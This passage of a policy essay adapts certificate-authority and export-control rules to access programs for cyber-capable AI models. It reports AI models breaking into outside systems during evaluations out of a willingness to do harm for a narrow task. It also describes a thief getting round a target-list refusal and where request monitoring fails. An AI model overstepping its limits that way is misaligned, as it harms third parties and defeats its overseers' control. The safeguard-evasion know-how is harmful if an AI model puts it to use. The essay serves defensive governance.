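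The exception lets companies send most of these products to most countries without a licence. It doesn't cover embargoed countries, and it excludes most government customers in countries such as China. Private customers there qualify only in certain cases, for example if they are banks or hospitals, or if the export is for responding to an incident. Wherever the customer is, an exporter can't use the exception if it knows or has reason to know that somebody will use the product on a system without the owner's authorisation.

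Consent is the right test because it separates the penetration tester's work for the retailer from her attack on the haulage company. But the exporter has to apply it before the sale, relying mostly on what the customer says. Changing the rule's basis from technique to purpose made it fairer to defenders but harder to check. US controls also generally exclude software that anyone can freely download, so they do little about attack tools that their authors publish.

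A government can revoke an exporter's licence or prosecute the company, but neither step removes software from a customer's computers. The abuse tends to come to light through outsiders, as it did with Hacking Team, an Italian spyware maker that the regulator had approved as an exporter. Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, had found traces of its products on the devices of journalists and activists. In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of the company's internal files, which documented sales to repressive governments such as Sudan's. Italy revoked the company's broad export licence in 2016. By then criminals had used exploits from the leaked files against the public, in some cases within days of the leak.

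### The model stays on the company's servers

Unlike these suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI can watch what recipients do after getting access, because they don't hand over their models and can screen every request.

Suppose Conti had paid the same front company to apply for Red Team Access. The application might well have succeeded, because the company was real and could have hired certified testers. But the gang would have had to send each request through Anthropic's systems, where a run of attacks on unrelated hospitals might look odd for a small consultancy. Anthropic would have had a new chance to catch Conti with each request, whereas Fortra's only chance was at the sale.

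| Situation | Seller of a copied tool | AI company that hosts its model |
|---|---|---|
| A customer starts attacking strangers | Hears about it from victims or investigators, if at all | May see it in the requests |
| The company wants to stop him | Can refuse upgrades and go after his servers in court | Can close his account at once |
| Somebody finds a way around the safeguards | Can strengthen the next version, while old copies stay as they are | Can change the filters for everyone |
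| A thief steals a customer's access | Has a copy he can keep | Has an account that works until somebody notices |

These advantages are large and grow over time. Suppose each request from a hostile user has an independent 5% chance of triggering a review. Over 40 requests, the chance of at least one review is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. For an honest user with a 0.1% chance per request, it is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. With 1,000 honest users and five hostile ones, reviewers would look at about 43 accounts and, if they recognised the attackers, find four of the five, a better rate than any seller of a copied tool could expect.

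The result depends on hostile requests looking different from honest ones. If the penetration tester's requests passed for honest work, each would have only a 0.1% chance of triggering a review. Forty of them would have a 4% chance, and she would be caught only if the reviewer doubted her story. Lowering the threshold enough to catch her would also flag hundreds of honest testers who do the same work. Inspection is therefore strongest against an attacker like Conti, which needs the model for many attacks, and weak against a professional who misuses it once.

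Hosting also protects only the model. Once an exploit is on the tester's laptop, Anthropic is in much the same position as Microsoft was after it sent code to DPTech. Anthropic could reduce that risk by returning only a confirmed flaw and a suggested fix, much as Microsoft now sends some partners descriptions without code. Many defenders need no more than that to repair their own software, but a penetration tester often needs the exploit because her client is paying to learn whether the attack works.

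## Root-program rules that still work for AI access

Root programs require CAs to apply under published criteria, undergo yearly audits, report their own mistakes and answer for their partners. Most of these rules work without a browser on the victim's side, but they need a gatekeeper that can check something and a firm with a strong interest in keeping its place. An AI company that hosts its own model can meet both conditions, at least when it deals with honest or merely careless firms.

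### Reasons a refused applicant can answer

A CA that wants Firefox to trust its certificates applies in public. It files its policies and audit reports, outsiders can comment for several weeks, and Mozilla announces its decision. Publishing the criteria gives little help to an impostor, who may know that a CA will ask him to prove control of a domain but still doesn't control it.

Published criteria are riskier for access grants, because an impostor who reads that a firm needs a year-old business registration can buy a dormant company. Still, secrecy hurts honest applicants more, since they have to guess what to send.

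Anthropic lists the evidence it wants from each type of applicant for Red Team Access. OpenAI's criteria are vaguer and include the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem, which a two-person firm would struggle to document. In October, Anthropic gave five grounds for refusal, ranging from the nature of an organisation's work to the tier the organisation requested.

A refusal could name one of these grounds and the piece of evidence that fell short. An honest firm that was told "We could not confirm your client reference" would know what to fix. A reviewer who suspected forgery could name the ground but not the evidence. Each company could also publish how many applicants it refused on each ground, so outsiders could see, for example, whether most refusals were based on the applicant's country. Public discussion of every applicant would not carry over, because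 Mozilla considers only a few new CAs a year and AI companies would have many more applicants.

### What an auditor should test

CAs also need an outside audit every year. The auditor checks the CA's practices against a published standard and writes a report, which the CA makes public. The audit protects people only if it covers the things that go wrong.

DigiNotar had passed its audits before the 2011 break-in, but the security firm Fox-IT afterward found unpatched software on DigiNotar's public web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers it examined, and CA servers that an intruder could reach with a single password. In 2016 Mozilla concluded that WoSign, a Chinese CA, had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated hash function. Mozilla stopped trusting new WoSign certificates and stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

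The AI programs already include some outside auditing. In-house red teams can show Anthropic a current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or SOC 2 Type II report, both issued by independent auditors. But these cover how a company manages security in general, and a firm could hold either one while its tester attacked the haulage company. Anthropic asks the applicant to attest that the controls specific to each tier, such as background checks, are in place.

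An audit of an access grant would be more useful if the auditor tested the controls herself. She could try to reach a forbidden address from a tester's laptop, or log in with a former employee's account. She could also phone clients to ask whether they had authorised the work. She would have to choose which jobs to check from the AI company's session records, because a tester who attacks someone without permission won't put the job on the firm's client list.

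The records don't go back far enough for a yearly audit. If the AI company deletes ordinary sessions after 30 days, the auditor can examine sessions from only about a twelfth of the year. The company could keep a brief record of each job's target and dates for longer than it keeps the prompts, or order shorter audits at unpredictable times.

### Reporting an incident within 72 hours

When a CA breaks a rule, root programs expect it to file a first public report within 72 hours of finding out, and a full report within two weeks. The full report needs a timeline, a root cause and a list of repairs with dates. "Human error" isn't enough as a root cause, since the CA should explain why one person's mistake could do so much damage.

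CAs have a strong reason to report a bad certificate promptly. It is probably in a public log, and if an outsider finds it first, the CA will have to explain its silence too. A testing firm is under less pressure because only the firm and the AI company can see what its accounts did. A reporting rule for grant holders would therefore need to reward prompt reports. An AI company could promise that a firm will normally keep its access if it reports an incident promptly, but will lose it if it hides one.

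The AI companies have already written reports of this kind about their own tests. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Nine days later, Anthropic described three break-ins in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* and encouraged other AI developers to conduct similar reviews. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic blamed an operational security failure and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

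*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but left out a batch in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic found that batch while gathering transcripts for METR in August, and it contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

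A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have exposed the January break-in any sooner, because the 72 hours start only when somebody notices the break-in. OpenAI's public report did help, because it prompted another company to investigate. Reports from vetted firms could likewise prompt other firms with the same weakness to investigate.

Some details would have to stay private until users had patched the flaw, but victims need a warning at once, and confidentiality terms can prevent this. In May, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had changed its terms so that Glasswing members could share key information outside the program. The change came amid pressure from lawmakers and others, who argued that restrictions on sharing findings could disadvantage smaller organisations. A reporting rule could use nearly the same wording as Representative Josh Gottheimer's letter to Anthropic, which said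 that nobody should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks.

### Confining a grant to named systems

Most CAs can sign certificates for any website, but an intermediate certificate can include a list of the domain names it may sign for, known as name constraints. If the list allows only names under one bank's domain, browsers reject certificates that the intermediate signs for any other domain, even if a thief has the signing key.

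Google has also imposed such limits itself. In December 2013 it found that an intermediate under a French government CA had issued certificates for Google's domains. Google changed Chrome to accept that CA only for certain domains, such as those ending in .fr.

Name constraints depend on the victim's browser to enforce them. A target system has no similar way to check whether an exploit is authorized, so a limit on targets has to apply earlier, at the model or on the tester's own network.

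The companies' technical limits currently mostly concern who uses a grant and from where. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* tells customers to use only the organisation, users, project and models named in their approval. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from approved internet addresses. These limits would make a stolen password less useful, but they would not stop an approved tester from attacking the wrong company.

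OpenAI relies on its general ban on unauthorised testing to limit which systems members target. It also advises members to specify which systems are in scope and to set the agent's permissions to match. That should help contain an agent that strays out of scope, but it is weaker against a dishonest firm, because the firm writes the settings.

The AI company could keep the list of targets instead. For each job, the testing firm would submit the client's domains and internet addresses, and the client would post a token to confirm them. The AI company would refuse requests that named any other target. If it also ran the agent on its own servers, it could block connections to any address not on the list.

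A tester could still paste in code without saying whose it was. A shared library has no single owner to post a token, so researchers who study one could instead be limited to a named code repository and a test machine with no internet connection.

### Seven-day keys and open-ended grants

Hardman objects to expiry dates on proof of identity, because an organisation founded in 1975 is still the same organisation ninety days later. But he thinks a privilege such as a business licence should expire, since it depends on circumstances that can change. An access grant is that sort of privilege, because a testing firm's owner and half its staff can change while its name and registration number stay the same.

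Anthropic already limits how long some credentials last. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to identify its account. Under Defense Access, keys for Anthropic's developer platform may last no more than seven days, and from 15 December 2026 members may not use them at all. Members in the two higher tiers must already switch these keys off. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement. A program uses an identity it already has, such as its role in the company's cloud account, to get a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent key to steal.

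A seven-day key usefully limits theft, because a thief who copies it at a random moment can use it for only 3.5 days on average. But the firm can create a new key each week without anyone asking whether it should still have access. Anthropic's guide gives no renewal date for the access grant, although applicants also accept separate terms that may set one.

The release of a new model is another reason to review a firm again. Anthropic says each tier includes "new models moving forward", whereas OpenAI requires separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

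A firm's permission to test a client's systems could end with the contract. Its general approval could last a year, or until the AI company released a far more capable model. To renew, the firm would confirm its owners, testing team and security controls. Software could process renewals for firms that reported no changes. Otherwise, 1,200 firms on one-year approvals would add 100 reviews a month to the work of an already overloaded staff. A firm handling an emergency would need an extension so that it didn't lose access while, for example, an intruder was still in a hospital's network.

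### The partners who approved certificates

The most useful rule to copy concerns delegates, the outside firms that do part of a CA's work. Some of a CA's partners only resell its certificates. Others, called registration authorities, have also checked applicants for the CA, which signed what they approved. This gives attackers an easy way to get certificates, because with a registration authority's password they don't need the CA's signing key.

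In March 2011, an attacker took over the account of a Comodo partner in Italy and used it to approve nine certificates, all of which Comodo's system signed. They included some for Google, Yahoo, Skype and Microsoft login pages. Comodo soon discovered the attack and revoked the certificates, and browser makers sent out updates to block them.

Comodo began restricting partner accounts to known internet addresses and requiring a hardware token to log in. Until the tokens were ready, its own staff were to review all partners' checks before it issued a certificate. Browser makers kept Comodo on their lists.

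Symantec's partners caused a much larger problem. In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer searched the public logs and found certificates for example.com that the domain's owner had not authorised. Symantec traced them to CrossCert, a Korean partner, and initially counted 127 bad certificates. Google then looked at four partners and at least 30,000 certificates issued over several years. Symantec objected that only the 127 were known to be wrong, but it closed the partner program.

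Google's main complaint was that Symantec had supervised its partners poorly and been slow to disclose their failures. Chrome later distrusted Symantec's certificates in stages, in large part for this reason.

Under the Baseline Requirements, a CA and its partner may divide the costs by contract, but the CA stays fully responsible for the partner's work, as if it had done the work itself. The CA also may no longer delegate domain-control checks to a partner. Root programs can therefore hold the CA to account instead of investigating every partner in every country, and the CA risks losing its business if it chooses partners badly.

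The same rule can work for AI access if the firm holding the grant has something to lose. An established testing firm does, but a shell company can close and apply again under another name.

### When the delegate works for the AI company

A handful of outsiders reportedly gained unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview in April through a contractor's environment, and Anthropic said it was investigating (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*).

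Anthropic was in Comodo's position here, because the contractor worked for the gatekeeper. But root programs could demand an explanation from Comodo and remove it if the answer was poor, while no equivalent body could make Anthropic explain itself. The company doesn't appear to have published what its investigation found.

Anthropic was more open about the break-ins during its own security tests. Those tests also involved an outside firm, which had built all four evaluations, and a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the incidents publicly under its own name and notified the affected organisations, which is close to what a CA would have to do under the Baseline Requirements. A rule on delegates should bind the AI company first, requiring it to report a contractor's failure as fully as its own.

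Such failures are likely when many people have access. David Lindner, security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos Preview across about 40 companies, and that a leak "was bound to happen". Suppose each account has a 0.1% chance of theft in a year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%, among 2,000 accounts, and about 7% among the 75 that Anthropic allows one firm under Red Team Access. Seat limits protect a single firm well, but 200 firms with 75 seats each could still expect 15 thefts a year in total.

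### Who may use a firm's grant

Both companies try to stop a grant from spreading beyond the firm that received it. If a retailer wants outside testers to use Claude, Anthropic says the testing firm should submit its own application. Under the two higher tiers, a firm can add only people from the team named in its application. It must also keep each tier's access separate, so that an office worker doesn't get attack tools because a colleague needs them.

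The separate approval for client work usually covers what Anthropic calls a managed service, in which the firm's staff run the model and review the results before the client sees them. The client never prompts the model or sees its raw output. The firm must confirm six security commitments and name a company officer who signs off on the service.

Anthropic now accepts applications for what it calls constrained products, which are built on the model but don't let customers direct it. These products can use only Defense Access and must keep data retention on. A firm that serves customers without approval can lose its place in the program.

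In Daybreak, only approved partners may serve customers, and OpenAI says access to the models stays with the partner. The safeguards can include defined testing scopes, logging and human oversight, depending on the work.

These rules are stricter than Symantec's partner program was, since the customer gets the results but never the ability to produce more. They are less clear about freelancers. A tester may work for several firms, and each may assume that another has checked her laptop. The simplest solution is to copy the CA rule and make each firm responsible for everyone who uses its grant, as if they were all employees. If a thief uses a freelancer's account, the firm must report it, find out how it happened and fix the cause.

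Stronger logins make such a theft less likely. When a tester logs in with a hardware security key, the key signs a challenge tied to the website's address. A signature made on a fake login page won't work on the real site, so the fake page's owner can't reuse it as they could a password or a texted code.

OpenAI has tightened this requirement during the year. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) required individuals with access to its most capable cyber models to use phishing-resistant logins from 1 June. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. Advanced Account Security also shortens sessions, alerts users to new logins and turns off account recovery by email. By October, individual members needed a physical key, because a passkey stored in software no longer qualified. This requirement and the list of approved addresses for GPT-6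 Cyber are much the same as Comodo's remedies in 2011.

Malware on a tester's laptop can still take over a session after she has logged in. Shorter sessions give the attacker less time, but even a short session may be enough.

### A small firm loses an account

Suppose a testing firm with four employees and one freelancer applies under these adapted rules. It has no well-known accreditation, so it sends its business registration, two testers' certifications and a client reference. The AI company admits it and approves its service for clients. On 2 March a retail client posts tokens for three domains, and the firm receives permission to test them until 30 April.

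On 10 April, a thief uses malware on the freelancer's work laptop to take over his session. The thief asks the model to attack the haulage company, but the model refuses because the company isn't on the list. The thief then pastes in code from a library that thousands of businesses use, without naming a target, and gets a working exploit, which he saves.

The freelancer notices a strange session on 14 April and tells the firm, which closes the account. The firm has until 17 April to send its first report and until 28 April to send the full one, and it can't satisfy the rule by blaming the freelancer. The AI company opens the sessions from 10 April on, finds the exploit and warns the library's maintainers.

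| Rule | What it limits in this case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Guesswork by an honest firm about what to send | The papers can't predict a theft |
| Hardware key | Use of a stolen password | Malware can use an open session |
| Named systems | A direct attack on the haulage company | Requests that name no target |
| Responsibility for delegates | The firm's temptation to ignore a freelancer's laptop | A firm with nothing to lose may not care |
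| Report within 72 hours | The time before maintainers hear of the flaw | The clock starts only when somebody notices |
| End date | Use of the grant after 30 April | Up to 20 days of use if nobody notices |
| Audit | Weak laptop controls, if the auditor tests them | The theft may come before the audit |

The report is most useful after the theft, because the AI company can use it to find the exploit while the company still has the session. If the firm had waited until 20 May to report, an AI company that deletes sessions after 30 days would have lost the evidence.

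Even with a prompt report, the thief still has his exploit, and none of the rules will stop him from using it on the haulage company before the flaw is patched. But the rules have limited him to what he could produce in four days and given the maintainers an early warning.

### Shared standards and who can afford them

A firm that had to follow different rules for Anthropic and OpenAI would spend money on extra paperwork without making anyone safer. Several proposals would give the two companies a common set of rules. Comcast authors proposed a public framework for Aspen Digital that would require recipients to handle access securely, test in a structured way and promptly share what they learn. They modeled it on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which people report a flaw privately and give the maintainers time to fix it. That practice grew from informal habits into international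 standards.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published on 21 October 2026, OpenAI calls on governments to set legal safety and security requirements for developers, companies that host models, businesses that deploy them and users. Each would have to secure the systems they control. Such a law could cover both the AI company's own contractor and the testing firm's freelancer. The Aspen Digital framework would probably be quicker to adopt because it needs no new licensing regime.

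Either approach could favour large firms. Suppose a yearly audit costs $30,000. A firm with 75 seats would pay $400 a seat, while a firm with five would pay $6,000 a seat. The larger firm probably also has managed laptops and a compliance department already. Ee and Kraprayoon noted in June that Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI lets individuals apply for its attack-testing tiers.

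OpenAI and Anthropic offer defenders some help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in September for subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships to protect essential services. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects regular free scans with the company's strongest models. Anthropic also started a program that sends engineers to organisations protecting the control systems behind power grids, water supplies and transport.

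This is valuable for water companies and volunteer maintainers, who mainly want to protect their own systems. It is much less useful to an independent researcher who looks for flaws in other people's products, because she needs to direct the model herself.

The rules could also be lighter for people who need less access. A researcher who studies one library on an isolated machine doesn't need the same audit as a firm that tests banks' live systems by attacking them. Automation could lower the cost further, as it did when Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates. An AI company could offer researchers a workspace on its own servers, with network limits, logging and an end date built in. The researcher would prove her identity and name the software she wanted to study, and the company would maintain the controls.

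She would save the cost of the audit and the managed laptop, but the AI company would hold all her unpublished findings. After the dispute over Daybreak sessions, some researchers would probably refuse that arrangement.
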